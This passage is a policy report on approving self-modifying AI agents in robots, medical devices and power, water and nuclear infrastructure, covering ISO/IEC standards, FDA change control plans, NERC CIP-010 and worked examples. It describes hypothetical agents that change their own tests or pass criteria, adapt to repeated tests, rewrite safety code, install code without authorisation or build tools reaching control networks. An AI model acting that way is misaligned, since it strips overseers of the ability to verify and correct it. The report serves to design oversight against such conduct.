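| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
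|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | PL a | No equivalent |
| 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | PL b | SIL 1 |
| 1 to 3 in 1,000,000 | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | PL e | SIL 3 |

Industrial robots are commonly required to meet PL d, a safety level that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing would take about three million hours without such a failure, or 342 years for a single arm running continuously. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the hardware, its backup channels and its ability to detect faults.

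This calculation doesn't work for software errors, because software doesn't wear out. A bug causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The standards address these errors through careful specification, design, review and testing. If an agent rewrites a safety function, that earlier work doesn't cover the new code. IEC 61508 requires engineers to analyse the impact of each modification and repeat the affected parts of the safety process. Its 2010 edition also advises against software that reconfigures itself during operation at SIL 2 and above.

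For industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025 sets out the functional safety requirements more explicitly than the 2011 edition did. Its two parts cover the robot and the complete robot installation. However, it has no separate procedure for approving a safety function that keeps learning after deployment.

Two technical reports address AI more directly, though neither sets binding requirements. ISO/TR 22100-5:2021 explains how to include machine learning in a machine's risk assessment if the machine stays within specified limits. It excludes AI used in safety systems and machines designed to go beyond those limits. It is therefore relevant to an agent that plans how a robot picks up items, but not to one that decides when the robot should stop for a person.

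ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 classifies AI partly by its role in relation to a safety function. The AI may be part of the safety function, help engineers develop it, influence it indirectly, or be separated enough to have no influence on it. An approver can use these distinctions to check claims that an agent is "not safety-related", since a planner that shares a computer with the safety software may still slow that software down. ISO and IEC have been developing a further series, TS 22440, to turn guidance on AI and functional safety into requirements.

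### Workplace robots in the United States and software updates in cars

The United States does not require an outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems in workplace machines, as the EU does. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard for robots, and ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which adopts ISO 10218:2025, is voluntary. Employers must still follow general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting off their power during maintenance, and keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. An employer can therefore introduce a self-modifying robot arm without prior federal approval, but remains responsible if the arm endangers workers.

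Road vehicles have more developed rules for software updates. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers new cars in the EU, a carmaker needs a certified system for managing updates. Before releasing an update, the carmaker must check whether it affects any approved function. If it does, the carmaker may need an extension of that approval. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to its previous software version or to a safe state.

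In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and generally don't need approval before releasing an update. Regulators can require a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect, and the remedy may be a software update.

Both systems depend on the carmaker knowing what an update contains before it reaches the car. A car that rewrote its own braking software on the road would bypass the checks in UN Regulation No. 156. A robot maker can still follow the same sequence by identifying each version, checking what it affects and obtaining any required approval before installing it.

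### Two designs for the warehouse arm

#### The agent plans picks behind a fixed safety controller

In this design, the agent chooses which box to pick and how to grasp it. A separate controller limits the arm's speed and stops it when a scanner detects someone too close. The agent can't change the controller, the scanner or their settings.

The arm falls outside the two AI categories because the part that evolves doesn't ensure a safety function. Unless another listed category applies, the arm's maker can do the conformity assessment. The makers of a separately sold scanner and safety controller can also assess their own products if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body.

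The weekly updates can then continue without a notified body, as long as they stay within the maker's plan and the limits in its risk assessment. The operator should check three things after each update:

- Loads, speeds and braking still match the values used to set the safe distance from people.
- The agent still has no way to change the safety controller, including through a shared network or maintenance account.
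- A poor grasp can't injure anyone.

Under the regulation, control systems must prevent the machine from dropping or throwing what it holds, a risk that is easy to overlook. A controller that only watches for people nearby won't stop a badly gripped box from falling on someone's foot. If safety depends on the agent choosing a good grasp, the maker can no longer treat the agent as only a planner. The maker could instead limit the weight of the boxes, use a gripper that holds on if power fails, and keep people out of the area where a box could fall.

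With this design, the operator still has to decide whether to accept the current candidate, which broke four simulated tasks near people. If those failures were missed picks, they don't affect the controller's protection, but if they were dropped boxes, the operator has to resolve them before release.

#### The agent rewrites the safety function

If the agent can also change the software that detects people and decides when to slow or stop the arm, the system falls within the AI categories, so its maker needs a notified body.

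Even after a machine passes a type examination, its maker must inform the notified body of any modification that may affect compliance and get further approval for it. The agent might propose a new version every week, and assessing each one could easily take longer than that. The regulation also forbids changes to safety settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, even if the maker planned for the system to learn.

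An agent that can only make the arm more cautious would be easier to justify. For example, it could enlarge the zone where the arm slows down but never shrink it below the tested minimum. Engineers would still have to test the whole permitted range, because a sudden stop can make the arm drop a box.

For larger changes, the agent can work on a copy that isn't connected to the arm. Engineers then verify its proposal, obtain any necessary approval and install it as a fixed version. The safety function can no longer adapt quickly, but the operator can still update the picking agent every week. This arrangement is better for most warehouses because frequent updates help mainly by improving picking.

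## Getting approval for medical systems that change themselves

A warehouse can put a fixed safety controller between its agent and the people nearby, but a hospital often can't, because a patient's safety may depend directly on the agent's output. Although a pump can cap the dose an agent requests, no simple controller can detect when an agent has failed to sound an alarm, so the regulator has to assess the self-modifying agent itself.

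### Why device approval assumes a locked system

Regulators authorise a medical device based on evidence about one version of it. AI devices have traditionally fitted this approach by using locked models, which don't change with use and always give the same result for the same input, as Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues explain in *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026).

In the United States, most makers of medical devices get authorisation by showing that their device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. New types of device and high-risk devices follow other procedures. After authorisation, the maker generally has to apply again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's target for reviewing the most common kind of application is 90 days, so if an agent made such a change every week, its maker would have to apply again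 many times before the first review was finished.

### Predetermined change control plans

Congress addressed this problem in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA may now authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device, and the maker can make the changes in the plan without a new application. The law covers all kinds of device, and plans are optional.

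For AI, the current advice on writing a plan is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It replaced the FDA's version of December 2024, which asked for the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device must reach. It also states how often updates will come, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital gets the same one.
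- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It fixes the pass criteria in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

Under the 2024 text, the protocol compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which helps prevent bio-creep. If a change fails its tests, the maker records the failure and leaves the change out. The maker may test again if the cause was unrelated to the plan. An approver should ask how often the maker has retested, since every retest gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck.

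The guidance isn't binding, and a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. But once the FDA has authorised a maker's plan, departing from it generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

#### Which changes qualify

The FDA recommends that the plan include only a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from additional makes of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. The device must keep its intended use. In most cases, the FDA also expects it to keep its indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. The maker generally needs to submit a new application to change the plan itself.

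#### Automatic updates

The FDA will consider plans under which software installs updates by itself, but notes that these are more complex to assess. It suggests that makers limit what an automatic update can do, and advises them to discuss the plan with the agency before applying. In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials confirmed that the guidance applies to devices that learn continuously and to generative AI, for which it has no specific recommendations.

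That allows makers to apply, but it doesn't show that such devices are in use. The guidance's examples are all hypothetical, and in each of them the maker changes the device rather than the device changing itself.

Most AI-enabled devices probably still have no plan of any kind. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, but most of those devices reached the market before the agency finalised its guidance. Officials told makers in the FDA webinar that adding a plan to a device already on sale is likely to require a new application.

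### A permitted change and two that need a new application

In one FDA example, intensive care software analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

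The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original version detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is 2 percentage points. If a retrained version gives significantly fewer false alarms and the test data rule out a detection rate below 88%, the maker can install it without a new application once it has updated the labelling, told users and documented the change.

In the FDA's second scenario, the maker notices that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. Doctors would probably welcome the extra warning, but the maker must submit a new application before offering it, because the plan didn't include this function and its protocol had no method for testing such predictions.

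A change allowed by the plan can also require a new application if the maker doesn't follow the planned method. In another example, software recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The maker retrains the model for those patients but has to use a different reference standard, the method for establishing the correct answer, so the change requires a new application.

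### Changes that nobody has thought of

A self-modifying agent may well discover something like the early warning of instability, and no plan can list such discoveries in advance. A maker might try to get around this by writing a plan that specifies required results instead of individual changes. The plan would allow any new code or weights, as long as the device's inputs, outputs and intended use stay the same and the new version passes fixed tests.

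There is a reasonable argument for approving medical systems that change themselves. The FDA lets makers retrain neural networks even though nobody knows the new weights beforehand. It relies on the training method and the tests.

Retraining usually leaves the software's structure alone, so engineers have some idea of what can go wrong. A rewritten program, however, might contain a special case that affects one patient in 10,000 and never comes up in testing. The guidance also asks makers to justify each change to a model's architecture and to assess the risks of each modification. A maker can hardly do either for code that the agent hasn't written yet. A plan based on results is therefore only as reliable as its tests, and tighter limits on what the agent can change make it more plausible.

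Suppose an agent runs the intensive care monitor and revises itself. The guidance was not written for such agents, so the answers in this table are interpretations of it.

| What the agent does | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrains the alarm model on new data from the same sensors | Yes, if the maker specifies the method and tests |
| Accepts a new blood pressure sensor that meets listed specifications | Yes |
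| Adjusts the alarm to one hospital's patients | Possibly, if the plan explains when and how sites may differ |
| Saves notes on past patients and uses them for later ones | Unclear, because the guidance concentrates on retraining |
| Rewrites the alarm code | Only within narrow limits that the maker can test |
| Adds a prediction of future instability | No, if the plan didn't include it |
| Changes its own tests or pass criteria | No, because this changes the plan |

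The last row rules out one form of recursive self-improvement. An agent may suggest a better training method or a better test, but the maker can't adopt it under the existing plan if it departs from the protocol. The plan therefore partly fills the role of the independent evaluator that Zhou and colleagues place outside the system.

For now, the most practical arrangement is to keep the agent in the maker's laboratory, as with a robot's safety functions. Staff compare each of its proposals with the plan, test those that match under the protocol, and save the rest for a new application, which can cover several at once. Every version used in a hospital will then have passed tests that the FDA has seen.

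### Telling a better model from easier patients

A protocol may test each version on recent patients so that the results reflect current practice. Scores from different versions are then hard to compare, because a higher score may only mean that the new patients were easier to diagnose. In a research paper that is not agency policy, Burgon and colleagues at the FDA propose three measurements to separate changes in the system from changes in the patients.

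Let $S(M_V \mid D_V)$ be the score of version $V$ of the model on the test data gathered for that version. The first two measurements are

$$\text{learning} = S(M_V \mid D_V) - S(M_{V-1} \mid D_V),$$

$$\text{potential} = S(M_{V-1} \mid D_{V-1}) - S(M_{V-1} \mid D_V).$$

Learning is the new version's advantage over the old one on the same new patients. Potential is how much the old version's score falls when it moves from the old patients to the new ones, which is the loss an update could make up. Subtracting potential from learning leaves the ordinary change in score:

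$$\text{learning} - \text{potential} = S(M_V \mid D_V) - S(M_{V-1} \mid D_{V-1}).$$

Suppose a system scores 0.6 before an update and 0.8 after it, with the second score measured on new patients. If the old version also scores 0.8 on the new patients, learning is zero because the update did not raise the score. If the old version still scores 0.6 on them, learning is 0.2 and the whole gain comes from the update.

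The third measurement, retention, is the new version's average score on all the earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones:

$$\text{retention} = \sum_{v=0}^{V-1} w_v\, S(M_V \mid D_v), \qquad w_v \propto e^{-0.5\,(V-1-v)}.$$

After four updates, the most recent of the earlier test sets counts for 46% of the average and the original one for 10%, so a fall of 20 points on the original patients would lower retention by only 2 points. Makers can choose to have the weights decay more slowly, and should if the hospital still treats patients like those in the original test set.

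#### Three simulated shifts in patients

Burgon and colleagues tried the measurements on a model that classifies chest X-rays. They simulated changes in the patient population by gradually replacing images from one source or type of X-ray equipment with images from another. Each experiment had an original model and four updates, with each version trained on 1,050 patients and tested on 300. They repeated each experiment 25 times.

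In the first experiment, one population gradually replaced another. Potential peaked when the new population first appeared, learning followed it closely, and both the score and retention stayed fairly stable. The model was adapting without losing what it had learned earlier.

The second experiment used the same patients, but the researchers froze all but the last layer of the network after the original training. Learning never reached potential, so the score fell gradually over the four updates, while retention stayed fairly stable. An approver who looked only at retention would have missed the decline, and would have needed more than the score to see that the model was failing to adapt.

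The third experiment introduced two new populations in succession. Learning and potential rose sharply each time. The score was highest after the second update, but potential was lowest then, so the high score was due more to easier patients than to a better model. When the third population arrived, the score fell slightly and retention rose.

The experiments were simulations in which every dataset had equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, so they don't show what happens when a disease becomes more common. The method doesn't specify how much learning or retention is enough, so it can't replace an acceptance rule. The method also needs a correct diagnosis for each new test patient, and if an earlier version of the system influenced treatment, confounding can distort the new data.

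It should still work for an agent if $M_V$ means the whole agent, including its code, memory and tools. The maker has to keep every old test set and a working copy of at least the previous version. That version may be hard to preserve if it relied on another company's language model that has since been withdrawn.

### How fast should a medical device change?

The argument for fast updates is that a locked device can get worse as scanners, patients and treatments change, and that waiting for permission to release a better version leaves patients with one known to be worse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too lax could delay access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, among others.

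The argument for caution is that once a system changes itself, the version treating patients is no longer the one that passed the tests. The new version may be worse, as happened in Feng and colleagues' simulation of changing conditions.

Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly monitoring would expose a bad update. Suppose the intensive care monitor watches 1,000 patients a month in one hospital, and 50 of them become unstable. An update lowers its sensitivity from 90% to 80%, so it misses 10 unstable patients a month instead of 5. The hospital would need data from roughly 80 unstable patients, which takes about seven weeks to collect, to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level. An agent that updates every month would have replaced the bad version by then, possibly with another bad one.

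If 20 such hospitals ran the same version and pooled their results, they would have 80 cases in two or three days. The bad update would reach all of them at once, but the number of additional missed patients by then would be the same, about eight. If the agent adapted separately to each hospital, which may suit patients better, the results would no longer come from one version, and each hospital might again need seven weeks to detect harm.

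#### Duties after release

US device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days. Hospitals must file reports too. These reports can easily miss a failing alarm, because a very sick patient's decline may look like the natural course of the illness.

For devices with a change plan, the FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance as they install updates. Its guidance suggests that the plan explain how the maker will link adverse events to particular updates, detect worse performance in subgroups, and decide whether to return to an earlier version. A hospital should ask for these explanations before it accepts automatic updates. To investigate an injury properly, the hospital also needs to know which version produced each alarm or recommendation.

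The FDA is still working out how to measure performance in use. In September 2025, it asked the public for practical methods, including ways to decide what should trigger a reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The American Hospital Association has argued that gaps remain in monitoring after release, the trade magazine 24x7 reports.

### Generative and agentic AI

The FDA's latest statement on generative AI is a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

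The FDA's discussion paper rates risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. According to Covington, the FDA proposes no separate framework for agentic AI but asks whether such systems need additional tests and oversight. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes some proposed tests, which would check whether an agent plans within safety limits, recognises errors in its tools and stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

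The paper also covers changes that neither the device maker nor the agent chooses, since many devices will rely on a language model that another company may update at any time. The FDA would still hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished device, and it asks how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such updates. A maker can reduce the problem by getting the supplier to keep a fixed version available.

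#### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the original tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of the device's work, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release covers only one version at one time and that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted.

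Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical about what will happen. The FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. Lenz also notes that the paper doesn't explain how makers should set the design requirements from which they derive pass criteria, even though generative devices give varied outputs and may change continuously.

For a self-modifying agent, this exchange is hardest to justify when updates are frequent and outcomes are slow to appear. The intensive care example needed seven weeks of data on one version in one hospital. Repeating the original tests before each update would help, because it doesn't require waiting for patients to be harmed, but an agent could gradually adapt to tests it takes repeatedly.

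By November 2026, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. In the meantime, decisions on individual devices may set the direction, as they did when the FDA authorised change plans before Congress legislated on them.

One such decision may already exist. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the care. However, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right if UpDoc's device had been cleared but was not yet on sale. Self-modification might be easier to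 approve in a device designed this way, since an agent could revise how it asks questions without changing the treatment protocol. The revisions would still need testing, because a badly phrased question can lead a patient to leave out an important symptom.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Such software also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, whose requirements for AI in medical devices are due to apply from 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain covered by the Act despite the amendment that removed machinery from most of it.

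Under the AI Act, changes that the maker determined in advance need no new assessment, much as under a US change plan. The Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption. It requires makers to tell their notified body about planned substantial changes, and for the highest-risk devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. An update exempt under the AI Act may therefore still need approval under the Medical Device Regulation.

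In the 2024 edition of their joint questionnaire on AI, Germany's notified bodies say they don't consider devices that retrain themselves in the field certifiable unless the maker ensures that the devices operate safely within the validated range. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of device law that would let makers agree on change plans with their notified bodies. The revision would also move medical devices to the same part of the AI Act as machinery.

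Makers in the EU must also monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or 10 if a patient has died. Great Britain has had stricter monitoring rules of its own since June 2025.

In 2023, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada jointly published non-binding principles for change plans. Under these principles, a plan should cover specific changes within the device's original intended use. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, US and UK officials discussed their efforts to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

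Until the rules converge, a maker may be able to install an update in American hospitals while a European notified body is still assessing it. The agent would then exist in two versions, and a good safety record for one would be only indirect evidence that the other is safe.

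## Meeting the requirements for power, water and other infrastructure

The United States has no approval procedure for AI in power grids or waterworks like the one the FDA has for medical devices. The binding rules mostly concern changes to a plant or its computers, and were written for changes made by people. An operator has to work out whether these rules cover an agent that changes itself, then fill the gaps with voluntary guidance and its own tests.

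### How operational technology differs from office computing

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes. The draft *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists industrial control, building automation and transport systems among its examples.

A waterworks has to keep its pipes under pressure around the clock, so it can't restart servers overnight as freely as an office can. A nuclear reactor often runs for 18 months or more between planned shutdowns, and a software patch that requires a restart may have to wait until the next shutdown. Control equipment can stay in service for decades, so an agent that updates every week may depend on devices whose software hardly ever changes.

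Faults can also spread. When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines and may overload them. Low voltage can cause a further drop, because the voltage support from capacitor banks falls with the square of the voltage. At 90% of normal voltage, a bank provides only 81% of its rated support.

In *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), researchers at the Carnegie Endowment argue that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They see a repeat of the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has exposed them to cyberattacks ever since.

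### Where an agent could sit

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe OT in layers. The first two columns below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. The third column shows what an agent could do at each level.

| Level | What it contains | Possible role for an agent |
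|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors and switches | Receive readings and move equipment |
| 1 | Local controllers | Adjust how a pump or transformer responds |
| 2 | Control and operator screens for one process | Send commands or warn operators |
| 3 | Supervision and data for a whole site | Recommend maintenance or an operating plan |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Analyse exported data |

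According to CISA and its partners, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. A self-modifying agent may not stay at its original level, though. An agent on the business network takes on a control role if it builds a tool that can send commands to a substation. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. A link that can physically carry data only outward would keep the agent out even if it rewrote all its own code.

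### The joint guidance of December 2025

The agencies behind the guidance come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties. It has four principles:

- **Understand AI.** Operators should learn its risks, check how its developers secured it, and train their staff.
- **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** They should ask whether a simpler technology would do, protect their data, and find out what AI their suppliers have built into equipment.
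- **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** They should assign responsibilities, audit and test the AI, and check which regulations apply.
- **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** They should monitor the AI, keep people involved in critical decisions, and prepare for its failure.

The nine government agencies warn that language models can invent plausible but false information. Their firmest advice is that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Safety here means preventing physical harm, as opposed to cybersecurity. The advice isn't binding, and it doesn't rule out using a language model to schedule maintenance, but an operator who lets a language-model agent decide when to shut down a boiler would be going against it.

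The guidance describes model drift mainly as a loss of accuracy when new data differ from the training data, for instance after a change in the production process. The agencies recommend setting safe operating bounds and watching for drift and for model changes that affect safety. They also recommend refining models with new data, so updating is part of the remedy for drift.

The agencies advise testing the AI first on dedicated test equipment and then in more realistic setups, including real control hardware connected to a simulation. The AI should enter the working plant only after enough testing elsewhere, and testing should continue after it does.

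Under the guidance, people remain responsible for safety. Operators should limit AI control without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. If an AI only makes recommendations, operators can pass them through their existing change-management procedure. The guidance comes closest to covering self-modification in its advice on AI that is "actively updating control logic". For these systems, operators should use safety thresholds, independent sensor readings or changes in the plant's state to create points where a person can intervene. The agencies don't specify who should approve the new logic or how to test each version.

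The plant should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, and operators should set in advance the level of performance that triggers the switch. Staff also need to practise manual control, since the agencies warn that relying on AI can erode the necessary skills.

### NIST's planned profile

NIST may provide more detailed advice, though it also cannot make that advice binding on private operators. In a concept note of 7 April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), it announced a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will apply NIST's general AI risk management framework to sectors such as power and water, and help operators turn their needs into requirements for suppliers.

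Sheh and Stanley list predictable behaviour, explainability, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing among the needs to address. In one of their examples, people watch a plant-monitoring system for changes outside the conditions in which they verified it. This resembles an operating envelope, but their note doesn't discuss AI that changes itself.

NIST is gathering comments through a mailing list and a group open to all sectors, according to its *Concept Note* page. Its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the concept note after an update on 30 September 2026. NIST doesn't appear to have published a draft of the profile, so operators can't yet rely on it for decisions.

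### Binding rules on changes

#### The power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, they are mandatory in the United States, and violations can lead to fines.

The standard most likely to catch a self-made change is CIP-010-4. It requires grid companies to keep a baseline, a record of the operating system or firmware, installed software, network ports and security patches on important control computers. The baseline includes custom software, so an agent that rewrites its own program will normally depart from it. The company then has to:

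- authorise and document the change
- identify beforehand which security controls it could affect, and verify afterwards that they still work
- update the baseline within 30 days.

For high-impact systems, such as those in the largest control centres, the company must also test the change before installing it, where technically feasible. At least once every 35 days, it must check these systems for changes to the baseline and investigate any unauthorised ones. An agent that rewrote itself every week could make five changes between two checks.

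These cybersecurity tests can show that a new program hasn't opened a network port, but not that it makes good decisions about the grid.

In March 2026, FERC approved a successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), as part of a package of eleven standards that adapt the rules to virtual machines (simulated computers that share hardware). The package takes effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) counts the changes to CIP-010 among the most significant for daily operations, so a company planning an agent for 2028 should design its records around the new version.

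CIP-010 doesn't cover low-impact systems, such as those at many smaller power plants. FERC has approved stronger security requirements for these systems under another standard, CIP-003-11 (Federal Register, 2026), but that standard doesn't require the same control of each software change.

#### Nuclear plants

US nuclear plants have the strictest change rules. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant's operator must check whether a proposed change affects the plant as its safety analysis report describes it. If it does, the operator compares the change with eight criteria. A change that meets any of them needs a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Two of the criteria are that the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident, and that it could create a type of accident the report doesn't cover. A change that meets none can go ahead without an amendment,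 provided it doesn't alter the plant's technical specifications, but the operator must keep a written evaluation.

For safety-related equipment, someone other than the original designer must also verify the design, so an agent couldn't be the only one to check code it had written. A separate rule requires operators to evaluate the cybersecurity of changes to protected digital equipment before making them.

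Most of these requirements would clearly apply to an agent that rewrites reactor protection software, but may not apply to one that drafts maintenance schedules. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations by late 2026, so operators should check the current wording.

#### Chemical plants and waterworks

Plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals must follow the US workplace regulator's rule on managing change. Before changing the process technology, equipment or procedures, the company must record the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and who must authorise it. It must also train affected staff before the changed process starts. Like-for-like replacements are exempt. New control logic that alters how a reactor heats up would ordinarily count as a change under the rule, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

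The rule can also apply to waterworks that store large amounts of chlorine, but US water systems have no general counterpart to CIP-010. Their basic security is often poor. As Greig reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (2026), attackers recently hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states, and many of the affected devices had default passwords or no passwords. An industry coalition responded by asking CISA for mandatory rules, but only for equipment belonging to federal agencies.

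### The EU AI Act's infrastructure category

The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The requirements for this category are due to apply from 2 December 2027.

Deciding what counts as a safety component is difficult. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover many systems that control a grid. But a recital describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it or the people around it and are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in data centres. By that description, an agent that monitors the grid for dangerous voltages would be high-risk, but one that continuously regulates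 voltage might not be, because the grid can't work without voltage control.

The broader reading is safer for an approver, since a recital can help interpret the definition but can't replace it. It also makes more sense, because a bad voltage controller can do at least as much damage as a bad alarm. AI used only for cybersecurity doesn't count as a safety component.

Makers of high-risk AI in this category can assess it themselves without a notified body. They must reassess it after a substantial modification, but the Act's exemption for changes planned in the original assessment applies here directly.

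### An invented example: a voltage agent rewrites its planning code

Suppose a US transmission company uses an agent to keep voltages between 95% and 105% of normal. The agent plans when to switch capacitor banks and adjust transformers. After a sudden line failure, voltages must stay above 90% of normal.

The agent rewrites its planning code to reduce wear on the switches. The new code needs 25 switching operations a day instead of 40, but it lets the voltage at the weakest substation fall from 98% to 95.5%. Losing the main line would lower the voltage there by another 6 points, to 92% with the old code and to 89.5%, which is too low, with the new code. A test of everyday voltages alone would pass the new code, because 95.5% is within the normal range.

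#### The agent only advises

A human operator reads each recommendation and decides whether to follow it. NERC's standards require these operators to be certified, and require the company to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if equipment failed. That assessment should show the 89.5%, as long as the agent can't change the assessment software.

Whether CIP-010 applies depends partly on where the agent runs. NERC's security standards cover computers whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, along with other computers on the same protected network. An agent on the business network that uses exported data may fall outside these standards, and then no NERC rule requires the company to authorise the agent's changes to its own code. If the agent runs inside the control centre's protected network, the company normally has to authorise those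 changes and check the security controls.

An agent that only advises operators can still contribute to a disaster. Before the blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, alarm software failed at an Ohio utility. The software didn't control any equipment, but without its alarms the operators didn't realise that their grid was deteriorating. The company should therefore test every version of the advisory agent on data recorded on past days, simulating the loss of each major line and generator in turn.

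In the EU, the maker might argue that the agent's advice is only preparatory work, which can exempt a listed system from the high-risk category. The argument is weak if operators have only a few minutes to act and usually follow the advice.

#### The agent acts within limits that operators set

The agent can now switch equipment itself, while separate software blocks any action that would take the voltage at the weakest substation below 97%. With this limit, the voltage would fall no lower than 91% if the main line failed, so the new code's plan is harmless. But the limit is valid only for the grid conditions that engineers studied. If maintenance on a second line increased the possible drop from 6 points to 8, the voltage could fall to 89%, and operators would have to raise the limit before the work began.

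The agent's commands can now affect the grid within minutes, so its computer probably falls under NERC's security standards. In a high-impact control centre, the company must authorise the rewrite and test it before installation. If the agent installed the code itself, the company could be in violation even if the code was better. The agent should instead submit its code to engineers, who test it with the separate limits switched on and then off. The test with the limits off must be run in a simulator, and it shows how much the plan depends on them.

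#### The agent controls the grid directly

In the last version, the agent reads measurements from many substations and acts without separate limits, including after a line fails. NERC's standards don't forbid this outright, but the agent might count as a remedial action scheme, an automatic system that detects predetermined grid conditions and corrects them. Under standard PRC-012-2, the regional reliability coordinator must review such a scheme before it enters service and before any logic change that does more than correct an error. The coordinator has four months for each review unless the parties agree on another schedule. An agent that rewrote its logic every week would produce about 17 new versions in that time.

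The agent might also fall outside the definition, because it could respond to conditions that nobody had predetermined. The company would then avoid the review because the agent was less predictable, so the company should ask the coordinator for a decision before using the agent.

Tests would need real control equipment connected to a simulated grid, although a simulator can reproduce only the behaviour its builders modelled. The company would have to leave short circuits to conventional protection equipment, which acts within about a tenth of a second. Direct control goes against the joint guidance's advice to keep a person in the loop, and it has the strongest case for being classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The company would take on all this to reduce switch wear, which the agent could also do while operating within limits.

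### Where the rules are silent

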